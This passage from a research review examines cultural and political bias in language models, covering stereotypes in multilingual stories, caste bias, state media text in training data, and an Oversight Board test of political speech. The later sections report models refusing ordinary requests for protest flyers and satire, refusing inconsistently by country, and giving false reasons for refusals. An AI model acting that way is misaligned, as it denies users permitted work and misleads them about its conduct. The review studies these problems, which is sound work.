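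These methods do keep minority answers, but they are less reliable at showing who holds them. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) counted 19 distinct combinations of beliefs in simulated answers before fine-tuning and between 244 and 374 afterwards, compared with 340 among real people. Fine-tuning improved the match for every ethnic group, but adding more data from minorities didn't always improve it further for them. Fine-tuning can also exaggerate disagreement within a group, as it often did for a model trained on Reddit posts in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026).

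Correcting a model's errors for the groups it predicts worst may shift the largest errors to other groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared a Polish model's answers about the importance of God with those of groups in China, Slovakia and the United States. They then fine-tuned the model on answers to other questions from the five groups it had predicted worst. The error for those groups fell by 17 per cent, but the worst-predicted groups changed from older Americans to older Chinese people.

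A model trained to predict survey answers may also become worse at other work. Jo (2026) found in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that a very small model lost its ability to write creatively after training on answers from the game show *Family Feud*. Cao and colleagues say their models are suitable only for predicting how a population would answer a survey question. A company could keep such a model separate from its chatbot and consult it when a user asks what people in a country think. If a survey has already asked the question, the chatbot could look up the published percentages.

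## Stereotypes in stories written in different languages

Unlike a questionnaire, a story can show what a model adds to a text when nobody has asked for its values, because the model has to invent details. If a user asks for a story about a retired woman, the model may have to decide whether she is rich, religious or disabled.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, looked for stereotypes in stories written by AI models in English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as a low income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The researchers combined 79 traits from 19 categories with 36 situations to make 2,844 prompts, and native speakers translated the components by hand. For every prompt in every language, 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini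 3.1 Pro, each wrote a story of about 200 words, which produced more than 650,000 stories. Three language models extracted the character's other traits from each story. The researchers checked the extraction by hand only in English and French.

### How the study detects an association

One story about a Jewish banker proves nothing, since some bankers are Jewish, so the evidence has to come from counts. For each pair of categories, such as work and religion, the researchers tabulated how often each combination occurred. They used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a table at least that uneven if the two categories were unrelated. Where the categories were clearly related, they tested each pair of traits separately, with a stricter threshold because some of the thousands of possible pairs would look related by luck. They also required a "lift" of at least 2:

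Lift = P(*b* given *a*) ÷ P(*b*)

Here *a* is the trait in the prompt and *b* is a trait the model added. If 2 per cent of all characters were Jewish, but the share rose to 10 per cent when the prompt specified a job in business, finance or law, the lift would be 5. The actual lift for that pair was 8.8.

| Trait in the prompt | Trait the models added | Models (of 23) | Lift | Average harm rating (1 to 5) |
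|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Conservative | Retired | 23 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Low income | Insecure work | 22 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Unemployed | Homeless | 15 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 |

Lift can be high even when most characters don't fit the stereotype. In the invented example, nine in ten financiers aren't Jewish, and someone who requested a single story would notice nothing. Lift is also unreliable for rare traits. One model had a lift of 116.7 for children being asexual, probably because of how the extracting models labelled children.

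The researchers found 1,580 associations in total. Of the 784 that appeared when they combined all the languages, human raters considered 118 harmful. Every model produced between 20 and 45 of these. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that people prefer on a public ranking site produced slightly more harmful associations.

### Who decides what is harmful

To avoid imposing their own views, the researchers recruited 247 people in Britain to rate the associations, with about eight people rating each one. The raters said how far they agreed that an association reinforced a harmful stereotype, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. The raters also said whether the pattern was common in reality, because an accurate pattern can still do harm. For example, people on low incomes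 have less schooling on average, but if nearly every poor character is uneducated, the stories may reinforce contempt for the poor.

With so few raters, the threshold that Le Jeune and colleagues call conservative can be lenient. The link between low income and insecure work counted as harmful although its average rating was 3.0, exactly neutral. A slim majority must have agreed that it was harmful, while the others disagreed strongly enough to bring the average back to neutral. The threshold may also miss harm outside Britain, because about 90 per cent of the raters were white and few of them would probably recognise an insult familiar to Hindi speakers.

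The 23 models then rated the same associations. In 77 per cent of cases, they agreed with the human raters on whether an association was harmful. On average, they rated associations involving age, religion, immigration, income or education lower than people did, and those involving gender or being transgender higher. The researchers interpret the lower ratings as a blind spot in areas that safety training has neglected. But the differences were at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and the British raters aren't a neutral standard. They may take stereotypes about gender less seriously than AI developers do.

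Every model wrote stories containing associations that the same model rated as harmful. Training a model to recognise a stereotype evidently doesn't stop it from using that stereotype.

### Associations in one language and in all ten

In all ten languages, models tended to portray administrative workers as women, conservatives as retired and Muslims as immigrants. Other associations appeared only in some languages. Stories in English often portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated and asexual characters as South Asian. Rural characters tended to be illiterate almost only in languages that the researchers link to developing countries. For a typical model, about half of the harmful associations appeared in no more than two languages. Harmless ones, such as old people being retired, were more widespread.

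The language also affected where characters came from. In Hindi stories, 84 per cent of characters were South Asian. In Portuguese stories, 80 per cent were Latin American and only 3 per cent European, which fits with Portuguese training text being mostly Brazilian. French stories were more mixed, with 31 per cent of characters from Europe, 24 per cent from North Africa and 10 per cent from sub-Saharan Africa.

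Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models reflect prejudices associated with the language they are writing in and write more harshly about minorities among its speakers. Before running the tests, they listed the minorities for each language, then compared the number of harmful associations about each group in that language with the number in languages where the group wasn't listed. Some results fit the conclusion well. Harmful associations about sub-Saharan Africans rose in French and Italian, those about Jews rose in French, and those about people from the Middle East rose in Dutch.

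In the full results, seven of the 26 comparisons with enough data showed a significant rise, four showed a significant fall and 15 showed no clear change. There was no significant rise for Muslims in any of the eight languages where they were on the list. That may be due to a flaw in the test, which could compare those languages only with Portuguese and Arabic.

Three of the four decreases were for Christians, who had fewer harmful associations in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese than in the languages of mainly Christian countries. This is probably because the word "Christian" produced a different kind of character in different languages. In English stories, 78 per cent of Christian characters had low incomes and 46 per cent were Latin American. The stereotype in those stories seems to be about poor immigrants, who are also labelled Christian.

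### Local text, English or both

Local stereotypes could come from local training text. They could also come from English, either through translated training text or because a model stores ideas in a form shared across its languages.

The local associations seem to come from local text. Stories in French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations. Dutch isn't a Romance language, which suggests that the shared region matters more than the similarity of the languages. American, European and Chinese models showed much the same pattern across languages, so the cause is more likely to be text they all trained on than any one company's choices. The amount of text in a language didn't predict how many harmful associations appeared, although ten languages are too few to rule out a link.

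The associations found in all ten languages are harder to explain. Models may have carried the link between women and office work over from English into Hindi, or they may have learned it from Hindi text, since Hindi speakers also write about female secretaries. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a stereotype that one community holds and another doesn't.

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, looked for such cases. They use "stereotype leakage" for the effect of one language community's stereotypes on a model's output in another language. They asked people from the United States, Russia, China and India how their own society sees 30 groups, using 16 scales such as cold to warm and poor to wealthy. They then measured how strongly three models linked the same groups and traits in each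 language, and fitted this equation:

*M* = *α*₁*H*(English) + *α*₂*H*(Russian) + *α*₃*H*(Chinese) + *α*₄*H*(Hindi) + *βL* + *C*

*M* is the strength of the model's associations in one language, say Chinese. Each *H* is a set of human ratings from one country, *L* is the strength of the associations in an older model trained only on Chinese, and *C* is a constant. If *α*₁ is clearly above zero, American stereotypes help predict the model's Chinese output even after controlling for Chinese stereotypes.

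GPT-3.5, the most recent of the three models, showed seven such effects. English stereotypes affected the output in all three other languages, but Russian and Hindi stereotypes also affected the English output. In Chinese, for example, GPT-3.5 associated immigrants with threat and dishonesty, which fits Russian and American stereotypes. The Chinese respondents saw immigrants quite favourably, perhaps because many immigrants to China are highly qualified professionals. Similarly, the model's Hindi output associated feminists with coldness and egoism, although Indian respondents described them as warm.

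This is reasonable evidence of leakage, but not proof. Only 151 respondents passed the quality checks, and some groups had as few as five ratings in a language. Among the Russian, Chinese and Indian respondents, 39 per cent used American social media, so their views may already have been partly American. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and nobody outside OpenAI could retrain it without English to see what changed.

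Some of what the researchers call leakage is ordinary learning from the available text. None of the American respondents chose to rate the VDV, Russia's airborne troops, so a model writing about them in English has little but Russian opinion to draw on. The stereotypes about Indian castes in the model's English output may come from the large amount of English that Indians write rather than from Hindi.

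Mixing languages isn't necessarily harmful overall. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, for which researchers trained models from scratch in 2024, found less bias in multilingual models than in single-language ones given the same amount of text. The best explanation for the stories is therefore that local text probably supplies most of the associations found in only one or two languages, while some others cross between languages in both directions.

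### Testing models on statements and debates

Researchers can also ask people which stereotypes they know and then test models on those, rather than discovering associations by counting, as Le Jeune and colleagues did. For *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025), 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages wrote down stereotypes from places where they had lived. They translated each one into English and from there into the other languages, and marked whether people in the regions they knew would recognise it. *SHADES* contains 304 stereotypes from 37 regions. One contributor added "kids are pure at heart" in Hindi, and others recognised it in more than 30 regions. Gender stereotypes were the most widely shared.

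The contributors also wrote contrasting statements, such as "girls like blue" for "boys like blue". With these, Mitchell and colleagues could measure which version a model finds more likely:

Bias = (1 ÷ |*S*|) log P(*S* given *B*) − (1 ÷ |*C*|) log P(*C* given *B*)

*B* is the opening the two statements share, *S* is the rest of the stereotype, *C* is the rest of the contrast, and |*S*| and |*C*| are their lengths in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. For example, the stereotype "nail polish is for girls" can be compared with the same sentence ending in "boys". If the model gives "girls" a probability of 0.3 and "boys" 0.2, and each is one token, the score is log(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.41. The highest average the researchers highlight was 0.43, for the largest Qwen2 model on Chinese stereotypes about women. The smallest Qwen2 model scored 0.1 on Chinese stereotypes about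 men. A model can also give a common saying a high probability because it appeared often in the training text, so a high score doesn't always mean prejudice.

Chat models gave less consistent results. When asked whether they agreed with a statement, Aya-101 was among the models that agreed most often and among those that disagreed most often, mainly because it was the best at giving a clear yes or no. None of the five models gave meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi. Requests for essays were more revealing, because the models elaborated on some of the stereotypes, especially those about nationalities. All these models are small and now old. But *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), which tested paraphrases of the *SHADES* statements in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, also found that language matters. Language accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in how strongly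 models linked groups with traits, slightly more than the choice of model did (4 per cent). Nearly two thirds of the variation remained unexplained.

Argumentative writing allows more stereotyping. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) introduced DebateBias-8K, a set of 8,400 prompts in seven languages, covering women's rights, religion, terrorism and "backwardness". Each prompt told the model to write a debate between a "modern" expert and a "stereotyped" one, and to choose their backgrounds from a randomly ordered list of Westerners, Arabs, Indians, South Asians and Africans. Choosing at random would give each group the stereotyped role in 20 per cent of debates. In English debates on terrorism, GPT-4o gave Arabs that role in 89 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in over 99 per cent.

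The prompts require the model to pick a group for that role, so these percentages are poor evidence of what it would write unprompted. A model that had only learned which groups people accuse of terrorism would make the same choices. Saeed and colleagues reply that the models also invented detailed arguments for the stereotyped expert. In one GPT-4o debate, an Arab character argued that women who defy tradition deserve their community's judgement, though the prompt had asked for someone to defend such restrictions on women.

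Differences between languages are more informative because the task stays the same. In debates on religion, Llama 3 gave the stereotyped role to Arabs 95 per cent of the time in English, but to Indians 62 per cent in Hindi. For "backwardness", GPT-4o chose Africans in 58 per cent of English debates and 77 per cent of those in Nigerian Pidgin. The researchers conclude that bias grows in languages with little training text and shifts towards the people who speak them. Their Swahili results only partly support this, because the share of Africans in the "backward" role rose for DeepSeek and Claude but fell for GPT-4o (from 58 to 42 per cent) and Llama 3 (from 30 to 25).

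### Caste in India

Even a test in Hindi can miss stereotypes in categories its designers left out. The 19 categories in *StereoTales* do not include caste, the inherited social rank that still influences whom many Indians marry, so the test could not detect caste stereotypes in its Hindi stories. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) attribute such gaps to researchers' focus on race and gender, the categories most prominent in Western societies.

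Researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states, half of them with a request to mention caste where relevant, and compared the characters with census figures. India's government recognises several disadvantaged categories, including the Scheduled Castes, and calls everyone else "general". In stories about births in Uttar Pradesh, the general castes' share of characters was 54 percentage points above their share of the population. In Odisha, where the gap was smallest, it was 34 points. Hindus were also over-represented in all four states.

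Asking for "another" or "a different" story changed the mix of castes unpredictably. In Uttar Pradesh the general castes remained over-represented, while in Rajasthan some of these prompts pushed them below their real share. Seth and colleagues call the overall pattern "winner-take-all", because a group with a modest majority in the model's training text seems to appear in nearly all of its stories. The fine-tuned survey models did much the same when they always gave their most likely answer. If this is right, adding more text about minorities won't help much unless it makes them the most likely choice.

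The wedding stories seemed more progressive, with far more marriages between castes than in reality. The researchers suspect that the model chose the bride's and groom's castes independently. If *pᵢ* is a caste group's share of the population, random pairing would produce mixed marriages at a rate of

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

With three equal groups, random pairing would make 3 × (1/3 × 2/3), or 67 per cent, of marriages mixed. The rates in the stories were mostly close to such predictions. The model may therefore have been swapping group labels without accounting for how rare and difficult mixed marriages are. However, many of the stories were about families learning acceptance, which suggests that the model's output partly reflected the taboo.

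Newer models still have the problem. BBQ, a widely used American test, checks whether a model relies on a stereotype when the text doesn't give enough information to answer a question. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7 per cent on it. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses the same design but also covers caste, and hints at people's identities through their characteristics. The open models' average bias was highest for caste, at 0.60, where 0 means no bias. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the text did contain the answer, the open models' scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14, so they relied on the stereotype mostly when information was missing.

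### Knowing a stereotype without repeating it

A model can avoid a stereotype only if it can recognise it. It has to link surnames to the castes they suggest in order to write varied Hindi wedding stories, and it has to identify insulting sayings in order to moderate a forum. It learns this from local text, whose writers often repeat the same stereotypes in earnest. More local training text therefore makes a model better at recognising local prejudice but also gives it more prejudice to reproduce.

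Researchers already depend on language models' knowledge of stereotypes to build tests. For *SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), a model generated candidate stereotypes and people in 23 regions checked them, which produced a test set of more than 25,000 stereotypes in 20 languages. Publishing stereotypes also carries risks, so the *SHADES* team makes users agree never to train models on its collection. It restricts access more tightly for languages with few resources, where text generated from the collection could become a noticeable share of what is available.

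The simplest way to try to stop a model from using the stereotypes it knows is to instruct it not to. Le Jeune and colleagues tested two instructions on a smaller set of prompts. Asking for "fairness and objectivity" left the number of harmful associations at 94. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced it to 81, a drop small enough to be due to chance. It also reduced the total number of associations from 393 to 327, a slightly larger proportional drop. The second instruction seems to have made characters less predictable in general, rather than reducing harmful patterns in particular.

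Training a model to give unbiased answers may hide its biases without removing them. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models that seem unbiased when asked directly can keep biased associations.

*AMBEDKAR* (2025) instead intervenes while the model produces its answer, which can leave the model's knowledge intact. It reports less caste bias in several mostly small or old models. But someone still has to decide which sentences to suppress. For example, it classes as harmful a completion saying that the Kshatriyas, the traditional warrior caste, "constituted the nobility in India" because of their physical power. This is a caste stereotype if it means inborn strength, but a pupil studying the caste system needs to learn that Kshatriyas traditionally held noble rank.

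## Government speech restrictions reflected in model answers

A government's limits on speech can affect a model's answers even when no company has adapted the model to that country. Two studies from 2026 found signs of this in leading models, most of them American. One tested the same political questions in different languages, and the other tested English requests for criticism of different governments. Neither included a version that a company had openly adjusted to local law.

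The language comparison comes from *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that a state that controls its media also controls much of the text from which models learn about that country in its own language. Censors remove criticism, while state outlets publish large amounts of free text that repeats the same phrases. Some independent newspapers charge readers for access or sue AI companies to keep their articles out of training data, so state outlets supply a larger share of what remains.

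### Official Chinese text in training data

Five of the paper's six steps concern China. The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

They compared these articles with about 189 million Chinese web documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. For each pair of documents, they counted every sequence of five consecutive words and calculated the cosine similarity:

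Σ *aᵢbᵢ* ÷ (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the number of times sequence *i* appears in each document. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. If two documents each contain 100 different sequences and share 20 of them, the score is 20 ÷ (10 × 10), or 0.2. A match therefore means substantial copying, but not necessarily of the whole article.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched the official wording. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would keep most of the official wording. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the official matches outnumbered the Wikipedia matches by 12 to one. They also give a ratio of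 41 to one, but it compares official text copied anywhere on the web with pages from the Chinese Wikipedia site alone.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of official text in the models' output. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for phrases common on the Chinese web. The models had very probably trained on this wording, though it may have reached them through other sites that quoted it. The fact that the models memorised these phrases doesn't show that the phrases affected their political answers.

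To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to three versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. One version trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web documents. They then used the same English examples to train all three to answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 Chinese-language prompts about China with those of a model that had received no extra Chinese text.

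After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. Once each version had been trained on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on web documents said yes, as the original model had. The version trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

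This experiment is the only step that shows state media causing a change in political answers. The comparison with unscripted news also suggests that the official script itself had an effect, beyond that of the events it covered. But the experiment can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Llama was trained on the Chinese articles last, and recent training data tends to influence models most. In a commercial model's training data, such articles would be mixed with far more other text. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1, but that test has the same limitation.

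### The same question in Chinese and English

If official text has the same effect on commercial models, they should favour China's government more in Chinese than in English. In a test of GPT-3.5, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers to 70 questions about Chinese politics. Each pair contained the model's answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English, translated into one language so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. On average, they judged the answer from Chinese more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance, so the answers in Chinese were not simply more positive about everything.

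The percentage measures how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but not by how much. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that whether it is one depends on the definition. The Chinese answer is more evasive, but it doesn't praise the government.

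Larger models leaned further. With another model as the judge, the share rose from 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o, and from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

The slant persisted in answers to 822 real messages sent to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. In half of a sample of real political requests in Chinese, users asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, and in 30 per cent they sought information or an opinion. Some of the slant may therefore end up in work that users hand in as their own.

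These comparisons changed only the language of the question, so they show that language caused the difference in the answers, but not which Chinese text was responsible. People in China who have never followed an official script may still write more warmly about their country than foreigners do, and the ordinary web documents in the Llama experiment also moved answers in China's favour. English isn't a neutral baseline either, since English-language journalists have their own perspective.

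A favourable answer about a government could even count as better cultural alignment when alignment is measured against a national survey. If most people in a country say they trust their government, a model that praises it in their language matches them more closely. This measure doesn't show whether people trust their government after hearing its critics or have never been allowed to hear them.

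### Press freedom in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues then looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models about each country's politics in its national language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, the local-language answers were more likely to favour the government. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

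The pattern held when the researchers compared the local languages with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It didn't appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same local languages, so these languages don't just produce more flattering answers about countries in general. But this step shows only a correlation, and Turkmenistan also differs from Norway in wealth and in how much people write online in its language. Where little else is published, the government may supply most of the political text even without censoring anyone.

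The paper's audits ran between late 2023 and early 2025, so the models it tested are out of date. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. In a linear model, press freedom would account for about 79 per cent of the variation between countries. Newer models also completed far more of the official Chinese phrases, but this doesn't by itself show that they trained on more official text, because larger models memorise more text of every kind.

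Waight and colleagues say that no single step is decisive, but that the influence of state media on training text best explains all six results. That seems right for China, where they traced state media text into training data and showed that it can change a model. The explanation is plausible for the other countries, but they didn't trace any text there. The researchers add in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence the models.

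The same process can also make answers more useful. In a small additional study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence models too, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. A parent who asks in Danish when to vaccinate a child probably wants the Danish schedule.

State media can also reach users without affecting training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared the domestic news outlets that AI systems cited when asked questions in a country's own language and in English. State-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of those citations for questions in the local language and 6.0 per cent for questions in English. In 16 countries, AI systems cited these outlets roughly in proportion to their share of news traffic, but cited commercial outlets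 of similar size at only 0.61 times the rate expected from their traffic.

Tests of specific falsehoods give more reassuring but mixed results. In a test for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated ten false pro-China claims 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. But Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. Even chatbots that reject invented events can still describe the government in official terms.

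### Requests to criticise ten governments

The Oversight Board is an independent body that Meta funds to review the company's decisions about online content. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. The government varied between requests, but every request was in English and came from an internet address in Australia.

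The Board chose five places it calls restrictive because they actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five it calls permissive because they have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, it wrote seven requests about each of four targets: a named leader, a high office, a ruling institution or party, and the government in general. The requests were for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions and two texts about violence. The Board sent each request five times, for a total of 14,000 (10 × 10 × 4 × 7 × 5), of which 476 failed for technical reasons.

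Models refused 14 per cent of the requests for flyers and limericks about permissive places and 34 per cent of those about restrictive ones. The Board also counted a flattering or neutral flyer as a refusal. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, it estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places. The plausible range is wide, from 2.8 to 27, as expected with only ten places to compare.

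The averages hide large differences between models. The Board shortens two of the model names below, writing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "Claude Sonnet 4" and DeepSeek-V3.2 as "DeepSeek-V3".

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
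| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 treated the two groups almost equally, but it did so by refusing nearly a quarter of all requests, so equal treatment does not guarantee free expression. Google's two models behaved very differently, so a company-wide rule about foreign laws is an unlikely cause.

The flyers about named leaders show how uneven the refusals were. These are the numbers refused out of five:

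| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III, Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
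| Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer about Cambodia's king.

Some refusals cited the law of the country concerned. Gemini 3 Pro refused one request about Thailand's king on the grounds that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Thailand actively enforces its law, but the request came from Australia.

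Other refusals cited rules that the models applied inconsistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about Erdogan because, it said, it made no such material about political figures in any country, yet it made all five flyers about Trump. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused, and that a plausible but false reason can mislead the user.

### Opinions on governments and protests

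By contrast, models declined 41 per cent of requests for opinions whether the government was restrictive or permissive. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government than a restrictive one, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government.

Many of the models' answers seem to have confused whether a protest is justified with whether it is safe. Of the 232 answers that found no good reason to protest in the five restrictive countries, 57 per cent mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 per cent of such answers about permissive places. A user who reads only "no" can't tell which question the model answered. Loyalty to authoritarian governments alone doesn't seem to explain these results. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, never recommended supporting a restrictive government and usually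 cited human rights, but it advised against protests in all five restrictive countries.

The answers from DeepSeek's models looked more like support for a particular government. Both models always advised against protests aimed at Chinese authorities. Across the three opinion questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the Chinese side in all 60 answers, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 per cent of its 56. R1 favoured the Turkish authorities in only 2 per cent of its answers, so it didn't favour every restrictive government. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and Chinese law sets requirements for its models that American developers don't face.

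The models that give opinions most often have the most influence on these averages. Claude Opus 4.1 rarely gave an opinion, while Grok 4 Fast almost always did, and its opinions were usually negative. Grok favoured the authorities in 2 per cent of its answers about China, the same share as for Chile.

### Possible causes of the refusals

The Board could not identify the cause because it examined only the models' output. It suggests that models may pick up weak associations from their training text, and that later training probably accounts for the more consistent behaviour. Companies may also be cautious about legal liability. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who led the research with two of its staff, writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that inadequate checks by developers could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

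Concern for users' safety probably explains some of the refusals. Someone in Bangkok could be imprisoned for a flyer against Thailand's king, and most models refused flyers more often than limericks. The wording of the test may have made refusals more likely. Each flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, and the prompt text did not mention Australia. The internet address would have made no difference unless the software passed the location to the model. The requests about Thailand therefore suggested a user in Thailand more than one in Brisbane.

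This weakens the Board's claim that the models extended national restrictions to people abroad. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* (2026) quotes an interview in which Paolo Carozza, the Board's co-chair, described "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders". An exile who doesn't mention where he lives may well get such a refusal. But the test can't show whether a model would still refuse after he explained that he was in Australia and that the protest was legal there.

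Safety doesn't explain all the refusals. Turkey enforces its laws against insulting officials, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer requested about Erdogan. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, although people there can criticise the government freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. Some models may have learned to avoid any contentious subject connected with Taiwan, rather than copying Beijing's restrictions, which would be unlikely to protect Taiwan's president.

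Even when a user is in danger, a refusal gives little protection. The model could write the flyer and explain the law and the likely penalty, leaving the decision to the user, who may be a far better judge of the risks. Llama often replied only "I can't help with that", which doesn't warn the user of the danger.

Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) in *Fortune* reported that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) also reported no immediate replies to its emails. Before the Board's report, Anthropic had published that Claude scored 94 per cent for political even-handedness on the company's own test.

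The Board describes its test as deliberately limited. The difference between 14 and 34 per cent comes from only two wordings, one for the flyer and one for the limerick. The Board also turned off the cloud providers' extra safety filters and didn't test the chatbots that most people use, which have their own instructions. Developers have since released successors to the tested models. The results are good evidence that several widely used models treated governments unequally in March 2026, but not of how often users of today's chatbots encounter such refusals.

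### Dissidents and speakers of shared languages

Waight and colleagues measured how favourable answers were in different languages, while the Board measured refusals in one language, so the studies don't confirm each other. A model could describe Xi flatteringly in Chinese and still write a flyer against him. Neither study tested a request in Chinese for such a flyer.

Refusals and slanted answers may pose different problems for dissidents. Someone who is refused a protest flyer knows it and can rephrase the request or try another model, if one is available. A slanted description is harder to notice. A student in Vietnam who reads English can compare answers in both languages, but one who reads only Vietnamese can't. That student may also trust a chatbot more than a state newspaper, since nothing in the answer shows that some of its wording came from one.

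A company could remove the differences between a model's answers in different languages by secretly translating every question into English and the answer back. Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide a symptom of powerful institutions' influence on training text without ending that influence. It would also give every user answers that reflect the political assumptions of English-language writers, making theirs the default culture.

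People who share a language with a more powerful country may get answers with that country's slant even if they don't live under its government. In the Llama experiment, scripted news in simplified Chinese characters, the form used in mainland China, also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese characters, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A reader in Taipei may therefore get answers about Beijing that reflect the mainland's censored press, despite having a free press at home.

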